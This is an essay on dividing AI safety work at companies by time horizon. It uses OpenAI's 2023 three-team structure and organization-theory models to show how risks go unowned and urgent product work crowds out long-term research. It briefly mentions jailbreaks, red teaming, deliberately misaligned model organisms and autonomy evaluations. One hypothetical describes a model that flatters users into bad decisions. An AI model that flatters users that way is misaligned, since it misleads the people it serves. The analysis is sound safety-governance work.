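# Dividing AI Safety Teams by Time Horizon: Unowned Risks and the Crowding Out of Long-Term Work

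## What dividing safety work by time horizon means

A company that builds AI systems can divide its safety work by time horizon. One team handles the products people use today, another studies the models the company will finish next, and a third prepares for far more capable systems that may come later. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up the clearest example in 2023. The division is appealing because stopping a chatbot from revealing private data takes different skills and a different pace of work than preparing for a machine cleverer than its makers. But some risks may belong to no team, and urgent problems with today's products may take resources meant for long-term work.

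### What the teams do

A handful of companies build frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Their safety staff work on evaluations, safeguards, red teaming and deployment decisions, judging by the tasks listed in OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety*. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weak points. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model answers.

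Other staff do research that may not reach a product for years, if ever. Some work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations. Some work on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to check work that is too hard for them to judge unaided. Others build "model organisms", which are models they train to misbehave so they can study how the misbehavior arises.

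In the survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks companies to list their technical safety teams and distinguish "immediate product safety" from "forward-looking/fundamental research". Few companies separate the two clearly. In answers that Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, xAI reported one person on immediate product safety and a team of three who did both fundamental research and jailbreak prevention. In the 2026 edition, the Chinese company Z.ai listed its whole Safety Center, with ten or more technical staff, under immediate product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams by subject and did not indicate which category each belonged to.

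### Three senses of "horizon"

A team's time horizon is how far in the future people expect the harm it works on to occur. (AI researchers also use the phrase, separately, for the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete.) But people who talk about short-term and long-term safety often mean something else, such as the generation of models that a risk concerns or how long the research takes to produce useful results. These three often coincide, so it is easy to miss the cases where they don't.

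Jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, are already causing harm in models on sale today. Staff can block one particular trick quickly, but training a model to withstand tricks that nobody has thought of yet is basic research and could take years. OpenAI more or less concedes this in *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, an advertisement for a post in the part of the company responsible for safe deployment, which states that making deployed models safe "requires a breadth of new ML research". A manager who assumes that all long-term research is about superintelligence would misclassify this work, which is slow but would help today's models.

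Today's models can also cause harm that appears only much later. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, ask whether injustices perpetuated by current algorithmic systems could have irreversible effects on inequality, and how data-intensive applications will eventually affect privacy norms.

Very advanced systems are not necessarily far off. In 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on AI much smarter than humans. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, said such systems "could arrive this decade". In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it chose the word "superintelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability, and that it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop. So the company defined its longest-term team by a level of capability rather than by a date. If progress speeds up, that team's problem can become next year's problem even if the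 company's team structure stays the same.

The subject of a piece of research doesn't determine its time horizon either. Scalable oversight was part of the Superalignment plan in 2023. It is also part of OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* role on the Safety Systems team, whose stated purpose includes making deployed models safe.

### OpenAI's three teams of 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The argument for a separate team was that existing methods depend on people supervising the model, and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than they are. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, stress-test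 it, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up the researcher's work. Part of the testing would involve training misaligned models on purpose and checking that the team's methods caught them. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort. Fortune (2024) later reported that OpenAI had not kept this pledge.

The same announcement lists what the new team would not take on. Existing work at the company would continue to cover the safety of current models, along with misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and discrimination, addiction and overreliance, "and others". OpenAI did not say in the announcement which team was responsible for each.

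In October OpenAI added Preparedness, under Aleksander Mądry, to evaluate frontier models, from the ones the company would build next to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as able as a person across most kinds of task. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on December 18, sets out the team's duties. Preparedness would track four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human help. It would score each category from "low" to "critical", before and after safeguards, and repeat the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those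 that scored "high" or lower after safeguards.

The team also had to look for "unknown unknowns", categories of danger that nobody had listed yet, and argue for adding them. But OpenAI limited the framework, and so the team's remit, to catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people.

The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* describes Safety Systems as the team for current models, alongside Preparedness for frontier models and Superalignment for superintelligence. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* defines the Safety Systems team's job a little more broadly, as ensuring that "our best models can be safely deployed to the real world". TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) relays a report by The Information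 that the three teams replaced a single trust and safety division, whose head, Dave Willner, had left in July. That account must be incomplete, because Superalignment drew its first members largely from OpenAI's earlier alignment team.

The three teams' actual mandates overlap a good deal, although summaries present them as covering successive periods. A fuller description of Safety Systems, which OpenAI was still using in recruitment in 2025, extends the team's work to "future AGI", which was also the far end of Preparedness's range. Superalignment's first product was to be an AI system that could do research at a human level, which would also fall within that range. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a US Senate forum that the company's work on catastrophic risk aimed at solutions for both current frontier systems and those of "the longer-term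 future". Overlap can be healthy, since two teams may notice what one would miss, but it can also let each team assume that the other is handling a risk.

The arrangement ended in 2024, when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI also dissolved Preparedness in 2026, but OpenAI disputes this.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" bundle together

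Well before any of this, Prunkl and Whittlestone had argued that the two labels were doing too many jobs at once. They were writing about researchers in AI ethics and policy, who had split into a near-term camp and a long-term camp that were often hostile to each other. Looking through published definitions, Prunkl and Whittlestone found four separate dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the work concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
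- **Impacts:** whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the issue is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether the work covers harms of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. Writers switch between them without noticing, sometimes within one definition. For instance, one guide to AI policy careers defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but defined long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

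This confusion can lead people to argue against the wrong claim. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never depended on superintelligence coming soon. Bostrom's claim was about the size of the danger and the value of working on it early, and a survey about timing does not refute that.

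The four dimensions apply to OpenAI's three mandates roughly as follows. The placements are interpretations of the company's documents, and someone inside OpenAI might have placed a few differently.

| Dimension | Safety Systems | Preparedness | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Models in use or close to release | Near-future models, up to AGI | Systems much smarter than people |
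| Impacts | Mostly immediate | From the next model onward | Possibly within the decade, and permanent |
| Certainty | Often already seen in use | Measured or forecast, plus unknown dangers | Largely theoretical |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Catastrophes only | Human disempowerment or extinction |

Capability rises steadily from left to right, but extremity jumps from harms of any size straight to catastrophe. Overreliance, in which people gradually hand their judgment over to chatbots, involves today's models, so by capability it belongs to Safety Systems. But the damage would build up over many years and is hard to measure, so it fits poorly with staff whose work runs to the next release. Overreliance also does not look like a catastrophe in the framework's sense, and it matches none of the four tracked categories. The same is true of addiction and economic disruption, two more of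 the risks that OpenAI had left to existing work in July.

OpenAI's Safety Systems team may well have been handling these problems, but a label like "current models" isn't enough to establish that it was. Prunkl and Whittlestone also focused most of their own research on the slow effects of existing technology, because they thought the field had neglected them. They suspected that this neglect came partly from the habit of sorting issues into "immediate" and "very long-term." Applying their point to a company requires accounting for mandates, which may steer employees away from a neglected topic that an academic could pick up.

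### The two charges

A strict definition of coverage helps test whether dividing safety work by horizon leaves risks uncovered. A risk owner is a named team or person with the duty, authority and resources to act on a risk. A coverage gap is a risk that has no such owner for some period, even if the organization chart assigns the risk to someone.

By this standard, Preparedness did not own the risks it measured. It had a clear duty to run the evaluations, keep the scores up to date and send a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group, but it could only make recommendations. Under the OpenAI framework, the advisory group advised the chief executive or a delegate, who made the decision, could make it without the group, and was responsible for overseeing any safeguards. The board could reverse the decision. For safeguards, Preparedness was to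 "call on and coordinate with" other teams, including Safety Systems, Security and Superalignment. The framework therefore made the leadership the owner of a catastrophic cybersecurity risk. A risk outside the framework's four categories had no such route to an owner until someone made the case for adding it.

The other terms come from organization theory. Exploitation is refining and using what already works, for example extending a classifier to catch a new kind of jailbreak. Exploration is searching for new possibilities, for example a way to supervise a system that its supervisors don't understand. These terms correspond only loosely to short-term and long-term safety work, since the robustness research described above is exploration for today's products. Crowding out happens when urgent or easily measured work takes the time, staff, money or computing power meant for long-term work.

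Dividing safety teams by time horizon faces two objections. The first is that it creates coverage gaps, because a risk can fall between two teams' mandates or change horizon when nobody is responsible for passing it on. The second is that it fails to stop the crowding out of long-term work and may make it worse, because a separate long-term team is visible and executives can cut it in a single decision. Defenders of separation argue that a team with its own leaders and budget should be harder to take staff or money from.

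A company can have a coverage gap without crowding out long-term work, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company gives its long-term team everything it promised and never borrows the team's researchers for product launches. Preparedness-style staff test the next model for catastrophic abilities, and product staff test it for offensive answers. The model tends to flatter users into bad decisions, but neither group catches this because the problem is too mild for the first group's remit and too subtle for the second group's tests.

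Now suppose that every known risk at a company has an owner, including those at the boundaries, but the long-term researchers spend two months before each release helping with evaluations. They can still act on their risks, but later than planned. Long-term work is crowded out here even though there is no gap in ownership, and this could happen just as easily in a company with one undivided safety team.

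Severe enough crowding out leaves a risk unowned. A risk owner needs resources as well as a title, so a long-term team that loses enough of its people and computing power is no longer an owner in the strict sense, even if it remains on the organization chart.

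## Why urgent work displaces long-term work

Long-term work can lose time and staff even when every manager at a company values it. Economists and organization theorists described several ways this happens long before AI companies had safety teams. The causes differ, so a remedy for one can do nothing about another.

### Feedback that comes sooner

The organization theorist James March gave the most general explanation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He observed that the returns from exploration are less certain than the returns from exploitation, arrive later, and tend to appear further from the people who did the work. Staff who extend a classifier to catch a new jailbreak can see within days whether the jailbreak still works, while researchers looking for a way to supervise systems that nobody has built may wait years to learn whether their idea works.

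Organizations repeat what has worked, so they drift toward exploitation, where feedback is quick and clear, even if nobody prefers it. Practice then widens the gap, because results depend both on an activity's potential and on how good the organization already is at it. Suppose a team's usual method would be worth 10 points at full mastery, and the team is at 80%, so it gets 8. A new method would be worth 20, but at 20% mastery it yields 4. The team sensibly chooses the usual method this quarter. By next quarter, practice has raised that method's yield to 9, while the new method still yields 4. March pointed out that an organization can become so competent at an inferior activity that it never takes up a better one.

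March also simulated how exploration can fade because people come to agree. The simulated organization had 50 members and an official "code" of beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. Members gradually adopted the code's beliefs, and the code changed to match the views of members who were right more often than it was. When members conformed quickly, the organization ended up knowing less, because the code could improve only while some members disagreed with it. When the facts kept changing and nobody joined or left, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance. A modest flow of newcomers prevented this. Slow conformers supplied a disproportionate share of the new knowledge, but fast conformers got most of the benefit, so individuals had no obvious reason to conform slowly.

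The simulation suggests that long-term researchers who adopt the product staff's sense of what matters could stop exploring even if nobody cuts their funding. It doesn't include budgets or deadlines, though, and its results don't show how a real safety team would behave.

### Routine before planning

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described how routine drives out planning. Routine work comes with a known procedure, so a person with both a queue of bug reports and an open research question always knows how to start on the queue. The observation became known as "Gresham's law", after the economic rule that bad money drives out good.

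Acquisition Talk's *Gresham's Law of Programming* (2022) gives an example from US military aviation. In 1927 the military moved aircraft procurement into a new Materiel Division to coordinate it better with development. Procurement brought administrative and testing duties that took up more and more time, and long-term work on engines suffered. In this one case, the crowding out began when officials combined procurement with development, the opposite of what critics of separate teams would expect.

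Urgency can distort choices even when the stakes are trivial. In experiments the Press Herald reported, volunteers chose between two tasks, and 31% picked the more urgent one even though it always earned fewer chocolates. Many people also chose the urgent task when the reward was money, and in surveys people who felt especially busy were much more likely to do so. Most volunteers in the chocolate experiment still chose the task with the larger reward, so a manager can plan around this tendency.

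### Rewarding what can be measured

A third explanation involves pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) began by asking why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

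Their model carries over easily to a safety researcher who divides a week between two tasks:

- *t*₁ is the hours spent fixing product failures, and *t*₂ the hours spent on long-term research.
- *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is the personal cost of that effort to the researcher.
- *x* = *t*₁ + ε is what the company can measure, where ε is random error. It has no measure of *t*₂ at all.
- α*x* + β is the researcher's pay. β is a fixed salary, and α is the reward per unit of measured work.

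The researcher chooses hours to maximize α*t*₁ + β − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). (A risk-averse researcher also dislikes unpredictable pay, but the size of that dislike does not depend on the hours.) Now suppose the two tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that an hour of one is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. Cost then depends only on total hours, so it becomes *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). Moving one hour from research to fixing leaves the cost unchanged but raises pay by α. The same is true of every further hour until no research is left, so any α above zero drives *t*₂ to zero. The researcher would willingly do both tasks only if an extra hour of each paid the same. Since the company cannot reward research, it would have to set α to zero.

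Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Suppose that amount is 40 hours a week, and the discomfort of working *T* hours is as bad for the researcher as losing 2(*T* − 40)² dollars. The discomfort of one more hour is then equivalent to losing about 4(*T* − 40) dollars. On a fixed salary, the researcher works 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so the company can ask for 20 hours of fixing and 20 of research. If the company adds a bonus of $20 for each hour of fixing, the week grows to 45 hours, because 4 × 5 = 20, and all 45 go to fixing. A bonus of one cent an hour would also end the research, though it would lengthen the week by only nine seconds.

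Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when a job is worth nothing without its unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, with no bonus for the measured task. This holds even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

Nobody really reorganizes a week over a cent. But α need not be a cash bonus: a promotion for rescuing a launch has the same effect. And the conclusion survives in a weaker form when the tasks are imperfect substitutes. If the company measures fixing without error, the best reward for it is

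α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the company of one more hour of fixing and of research. *C*₁₂ is how much an extra hour of fixing adds to the burden of doing research, and *C*₂₂ is how much an extra hour of research adds to it. Suppose another hour of fixing is worth $100 and another hour of research $150. If the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half, because fixing leaves the researcher tired, the best reward for an hour of fixing is $25, well below the $100 it is worth. If the ratio is minus one half, because fixing makes research easier, the best reward is $175. The best reward therefore depends heavily on whether fixing and research help or hinder each other in the researcher's week.

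With two researchers, the company can do better by having one only fix product failures and the other only do research. The first earns the $20 bonus and works 45 hours, while the second earns a fixed salary and works 40. The company gets 85 hours in total, compared with 80 if both had split their weeks on fixed salaries, and it loses no research. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version for two identical workers and many small tasks. In their model, the employer should make each task one person's responsibility, because two people paid by results for the same task both bear the risk of measurement error. One worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should get the easiest to measure, with stronger rewards for results.

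This is one of the clearest economic arguments for separate safety teams, but it relies on generous assumptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom cautioned that employers cannot always separate tasks, such as working quickly and working carefully. The person who understands why a jailbreak worked may also be the best person to research robustness. Their proof about job design also treats the amount of each task the employer wants done as fixed, which matters a good deal when the budget is in question.

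### Firefighting

Urgent work can also take staff from the work that would have prevented the emergency. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) models a company that launches one product a year. Each product spends a year in concept development and a year in design and testing, so the engineers are always working on two products. Thorough early work makes mistakes less likely a year later. But as one project manager said, "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch," so when staff are short, they are assigned to the product nearest launch.

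In Repenning's simulation, the company recovered from a 20% rise in workload that lasted one year, but a 25% rise of the same length did permanent harm. Early work kept shrinking after the workload returned to normal, because each neglected product reached the design phase with more mistakes, which took still more engineers away from the next product.

The same equation works for a hypothetical safety team of ten, where a round is the time between two model releases. Late work means fixing problems in the model that is about to ship, and would take 4.8 people if every fix worked the first time. Early work means building tests and safeguards for the next model, and takes three people. If the team did all its early work in the previous round, one fix in five fails and someone has to redo it, so late work takes 4.8 ÷ 0.8 = 6 people. If it did none, three in five fail, and late work takes 4.8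 ÷ 0.4 = 12. In general, a team that completed a fraction *f* of its early work needs 12 ÷ (1 + *f*) people for late work. A team that finished its early work therefore needs nine of its ten people, six for late work and three for early work.

A crisis in a released product then takes some of the staff for one round only. The table shows what happens to the team after a crisis that takes 2.5 people and after one that takes 3.25. Late work in round 1 includes work on the crisis.

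| Round | Smaller crisis: late work needs | Left for early work | Larger crisis: late work needs | Left for early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 0 |

A difference of three-quarters of one person's time determines whether the team recovers fully or never prepares for anything again. The tipping point is one person on early work, a third of what the team needs. At that level, late work takes nine people in the next round and again leaves one for early work. The team recovers with more than one person on early work, but with less it gets stuck, and late work needs twelve people when the team has only ten.

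If the company had cut the spare person at the start, leaving nine people fully occupied, any interruption would have started the decline. Repenning found that, in general, the more fully a company uses its staff, the smaller the shock needed to start such a decline.

To get out, the stuck team would need more than thirteen people for one round. Alternatively, its manager could keep two people on early work whatever happened and ship a model with a third of the late work undone. Late work would then need only 7.2 people in the next round. But Repenning, Gonçalves and Black warned in *Past the Tipping Point* (2001) that unfixed problems come back, as dissatisfied customers put more pressure on the next product. They preferred to keep some staff unassigned and to cancel badly prepared projects before design began.

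Repenning and colleagues, who based their models on more than five years of fieldwork at US manufacturers, also asked why managers don't learn to avoid the trap. Moving people to a troubled project helps it quickly and visibly, while the damage appears years later and nobody connects it with the decision. Managers then tend to blame the engineers, whom they can see neglecting early work. Companies also celebrate people who save late projects. As one senior manager told the researchers, "we make a hero out of that person."

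The loop runs only if early work saves more effort than it takes. In the invented team, early work takes three people and saves six. If it saved fewer than three, Repenning's analysis implies that firefighting would stay in the project where it started. Tests and safeguards for the next model plausibly meet this condition. Research on supervising superhuman systems may not, since it might save no work at the next release or the one after. A company that borrowed those researchers for every launch would not spiral into firefighting, but it would also get no warning, because its products could keep improving for years while the research made no progress.

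### A person's day, a team's staff and a company's budget

March noted that exploration and exploitation are hard to balance partly because the same choice arises at several levels. Inside a company, urgent work competes with long-term work for each person's time, each team's staff, and the company's money and computing power.

Separate teams largely end the competition between urgent and long-term work for a person's time. A researcher with no product queue has no easy task to start the day with and no measured task to favor. The bonus that drew all 45 hours into fixing would not have that effect on someone whose job doesn't include fixing.

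Separate teams are less reliable at keeping staff on long-term work. In Repenning's model, the same engineers work on both products, so managers can move them without negotiating. The head of a separate long-term team can refuse to lend people for a launch, but the refusal holds only if executives back it when the launch is in trouble. Management researchers have studied how well this works in firms that put new businesses in their own units.

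Separating the jobs doesn't end the competition for budget. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model wants the research done and is only looking for the best way to organize it. A real chief executive also has to decide regularly how much research to want, and faces much the same problem as the researcher with the bonus, because investors and customers can measure revenue and launch dates but can't easily measure how ready the company is for a system that doesn't exist yet. Rearranging jobs lower in the company doesn't change what the people at the top are rewarded for. OpenAI's leadership failed to provide the computing power promised to the Superalignment team, even though it was a separate team.

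Executives' attention is limited too. Simon returned to Gresham's law in a later essay, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*, and wrote that managers never have enough time and attention for everything that may arise. Both crises and everyday work crowd out planning. A separate team's visibility can also make the budget problem slightly worse, since the same effort would be harder to cut if it were spread over fifty product engineers.

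### Learning from deployed systems

OpenAI rejects the assumption behind the argument so far, that time spent on today's products does little to help with later systems. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, and thought people could only practice for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It did this when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point in the series. In that case, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Releasing models shows how people actually misuse them and gives society time to adapt.

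If OpenAI is right, fixing products and preparing for later systems are complements, and a company that separates them cuts its long-term researchers off from their best evidence. This seriously challenges the assumption that the two are perfect substitutes. But the kind of complement matters in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, because *C*₁₂ concerns the researcher's own effort. If product failures only make research more valuable to the company, a reward for fixing them still pulls the researcher away from research. The reward helps both only if fixing the failures makes the research easier to do. That seems likely when a researcher spends a week working out why a jailbreak succeeded, but unlikely when they patch forty in a week without understanding any of them.

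OpenAI also limits its own claim, describing lessons from earlier models and training methods as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It says it tests for dangerous behavior in controlled settings before anyone has seen that behavior in use. Someone has to choose those tests, and recent product failures are a poor guide. If a failure would be catastrophic the first time it happened, a company can't safely wait until release to discover it.

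Deployment offers more practice on long-term problems than it used to. As models take on work that their users cannot easily check, supervising them starts to resemble the problem that the Superalignment team was set up to solve. But someone still needs time to learn from that practice. Studying the current model's failures to prepare for the next one is early work in Repenning's sense, which is the first work a company drops when it is short of staff.

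### Whether the work deserves the money

The other objection is that urgent work may displace long-term work for good reason. The results of long-term work are uncertain and distant, and some of it will concern systems that nobody ever builds. March wrote that organizations that only explore spend resources on experiments and end up with too many undeveloped ideas. Waiting can also be reasonable, because research on a future kind of system gets easier once researchers can study something closer to it.

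All this is true, so a shrinking long-term team isn't in itself evidence of a mistake. But the mechanisms above shrink the team whether or not it should shrink. Suppose a month of product work reliably prevents $40,000 of harm, and a month of long-term research has a 5% chance of preventing $1 million. The research is worth more on average, at $50,000. Yet a company that judged by results would see it fail nineteen times in twenty and would gradually move the staff to product work. If the chance were 3%, the research would be worth only $30,000 and moving the staff would be right, but the company would have seen almost the same record and made the same decision.

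Putting off long-term research also delays learning how to do it, which is easy to overlook. By March's account, people become competent at an activity by doing it, so a company that waits until the problem is urgent starts with a team that isn't yet good at the research. Waiting may still be the better choice for some research, and a company can decide that by comparing the work's likely value with its cost. But if launches just kept pulling researchers away, nobody made that comparison, and the team's small size is very weak evidence of what the work was worth.

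## What studies of ambidextrous firms found about separate units

Companies in ordinary industries have long had to run their current business while building one that might replace it. The established business has the customers, the revenue and the quick feedback, so it tends to get more of the staff and money. Management researchers call a company ambidextrous if it manages both, and since the 1970s they have argued about whether the new work needs its own unit. Their studies offer statistical evidence on separate units, which is scarce for AI companies, but the firms studied sold products like newspapers and contact lenses, so the findings may not apply to AI.

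### Three forms of ambidexterity

Duncan (1976) brought the idea into management research by proposing dual structures, one for starting innovations and another for carrying them out. Tushman and O'Reilly (1996) turned it into advice on how to organize a company, an approach researchers now call structural ambidexterity. The company puts exploration and exploitation in separate units, lets each have its own procedures and culture, and connects them through a senior team responsible for both. An AI company that divides safety work by time horizon is trying a version of this structure.

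Contextual ambidexterity lets each employee decide how to divide their time. *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity* (Gibson and Birkinshaw, 2002), a working paper published in revised form in 2004, gives the example of an employee choosing between an existing account that counts toward a quota and a new customer with slightly different needs. Managers try to create a setting in which people choose well, one that combines demanding goals and clear accountability with support and trust.

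Gibson and Birkinshaw argued that separate units duplicate effort, are poorly connected, and lower morale in the unit that exists to produce cash. They also argued that only the new unit learns to adapt, while the rest of the company carries on as before. But they conceded that when one unit does both jobs, roles become ambiguous and current work typically drives out adaptation. At an AI company, the contextual approach would let each product safety engineer decide how much of the week to spend on the next generation of models. This arrangement is the most exposed to the bonus problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where any reward for the measured task pulls effort away from the other task.

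In sequential ambidexterity, the whole organization alternates between structures. *Sailing into the Wind* (Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger, 2012) calls this vacillation and uses the histories of Hewlett-Packard and USA Today to argue that it can serve a company better over the long run than a steady balance. The argument assumes that habits change more slowly than formal structure. A company that has just centralized still has the contacts and working practices of its decentralized years, so for a while it gets some of the benefits of both. Safety staff would be working this way if they did research between launches and dropped it for each launch. But users would keep finding jailbreaks during the research phase, so a company could never stop product safety work for long.

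### Departments on different timescales

The case for separation begins with Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), which compared existing sales, production and research departments in six industrial organizations. The study used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives, according to a summary by Talking About Organizations, a podcast about classic works on management. Each department dealt with a different part of the outside world: sales with the market, research with science, and production with the technical and economic problems of making the goods.

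Lawrence and Lorsch found that people's time orientation (how far ahead they habitually thought) depended on how soon they got definite feedback on their work. A production manager can find out the same day whether a batch is good, while a research chemist may wait years to learn whether an idea was sound. The companies that did best economically had departments that differed strongly from one another and worked together well.

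Six companies are too few to establish a general law, and these departments all contributed to the same products. Still, the explanation fits safety work closely, because product safety staff and long-term researchers get answers at very different speeds. It also casts doubt on whether simply merging the teams would solve the problem, since long-term researchers would still wait years for results while working beside colleagues who get theirs within a week.

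### Thirty-five attempts at a breakthrough

The best-known evidence for separate units comes from *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004). With three colleagues, O'Reilly and Tushman examined 35 attempts to launch breakthrough innovations by 15 business units in nine industries. They grouped the attempts by organizational structure and counted an attempt as successful if the new product did well commercially or the company applied what it had learned about the market or the technology.

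| Structure of the project | Attempts | Produced the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent team without senior support | 4 | None |
| Independent unit tied into senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The performance of the established businesses also held steady or improved in almost every case under the last arrangement, but often declined under the other three.

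All four unsupported teams failed, even though they were fully independent. Unlike the fifteen ambidextrous units, they lacked the connection to senior management that gave the ambidextrous units access to the existing business's money, talent and customers. Four cases don't prove much, but they count against the idea that a company can protect long-term work simply by moving it elsewhere. Birkinshaw and Gibson similarly observed in *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*, an article for managers, that many research and business development groups had failed for lack of links to the core business.

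Eight projects switched to the ambidextrous design partway through, and seven of them improved substantially. Three switched away from it, and two of those got substantially worse. These comparisons are more convincing than the table because they compare each project with itself under both structures. But companies usually reorganize a project when it is going badly, and some struggling projects recover without a reorganization. Executives who reorganize also tend to replace people and move money at the same time, as USA Today's president, Tom Curley, did.

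In 1995 Curley set up an online news service, USAToday.com, with staff from outside the newspaper, on a different floor, under a manager who had free rein. By the end of the decade it was making a small profit but growing slowly. The newspaper took most of the capital, so the online unit ran short of cash and began to lose talented people. Its head, Lorraine Cichowski, was on Curley's executive team, but the other members saw the online unit as a competitor and had little reason to help it. Cichowski wanted to spin the business out completely. Curley instead replaced her in 2000, kept the units separate, and had their heads meet every day to go over stories. He also dropped the units' separate targets in favor of a shared bonus and dismissed 40% of his executive team.

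This separate unit had customers, a profit and representation in senior management, but it still lost the competition for funding. A long-term safety team has no customers or profit, so this is the article's most worrying case for anyone who thinks a separate team and a senior leader are enough protection.

In 1991, Glenn Bradley, the president of the contact lens maker Ciba Vision, canceled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses and gave the entire corporate research and development budget to new units working on six breakthrough projects. The units chose their own staff, rewards and procedures, and their leaders all reported to one vice president who knew the old business well. Over ten years, annual sales rose from about $300 million to more than $1 billion. It is hard to say how much the structure contributed, because projects that receive the whole research budget ought to do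 better under almost any structure.

O'Reilly and Tushman sorted the cases and judged the outcomes themselves, and they were already the main advocates of the design that came out best. They presented USA Today, their leading example, as a case of structural ambidexterity, but Boumgarden and colleagues used the same newspaper to argue for alternation. USA Today isolated its online business for five years and then reintegrated it, which does look much like alternation.

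The table shows one exception, which is that projects inside the existing departments did as well as the ambidextrous units when a breakthrough was meant to replace an existing product directly. Some long-term safety research is of this kind. For example, a better method of supervising a model's training would replace the company's current method, and the people who run the current one may be well placed to develop it.

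### Whether doing both pays

Surveys cover more firms than case studies do, but most don't test whether separate units work better. He and Wong (2004), in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, examined how innovation strategy related to sales growth in 206 manufacturing firms. Growth was positively related to the interaction of exploration and exploitation, meaning that pursuing one went with more growth when the firm also pursued the other. Growth was lower in firms that leaned heavily toward either. This supports having both kinds of work, but it doesn't show whether the same unit should do both.

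Gibson and Birkinshaw's study had many more respondents, 4,234, but they worked in only 41 business units of ten multinational firms. Respondents rated how well their unit's systems worked toward common objectives (alignment) and how readily those systems responded to change (adaptability). The researchers then used a statistical procedure to sort the units into four groups. Senior and middle managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with statements about performance, for example that the organization was achieving its full potential.

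In the main analysis, the same managers rated alignment, adaptability and performance. A manager who is pleased with the company may rate everything highly, which would produce a correlation even if ambidexterity had no effect on performance. Gibson and Birkinshaw therefore repeated the analysis using ratings of alignment and adaptability from more junior employees.

| Group | Units in main analysis | Performance, same raters | Performance, different raters |
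|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned only | 7 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| Adaptive only | 11 | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| Moderately ambidextrous | 18 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Highly ambidextrous | 5 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

The order stayed the same, with units that were only aligned still last, but the highly ambidextrous units' lead over the moderate ones fell from half a point to 0.02 and was no longer statistically significant. A cautious reading is that neglecting adaptation goes with poor performance, while being outstanding at both alignment and adaptation has no clear advantage over being decent at both.

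Single companies also dominate the groups at the two ends. Three of the five highly ambidextrous units belonged to one French automotive engineering company, and most of the aligned units came from another firm. Gibson and Birkinshaw added units from other companies to the aligned group as a check, and the ranking stayed the same. The performance ratings correlated strongly (0.75) with financial results relative to competitors, but this check compared ten whole firms rather than individual units.

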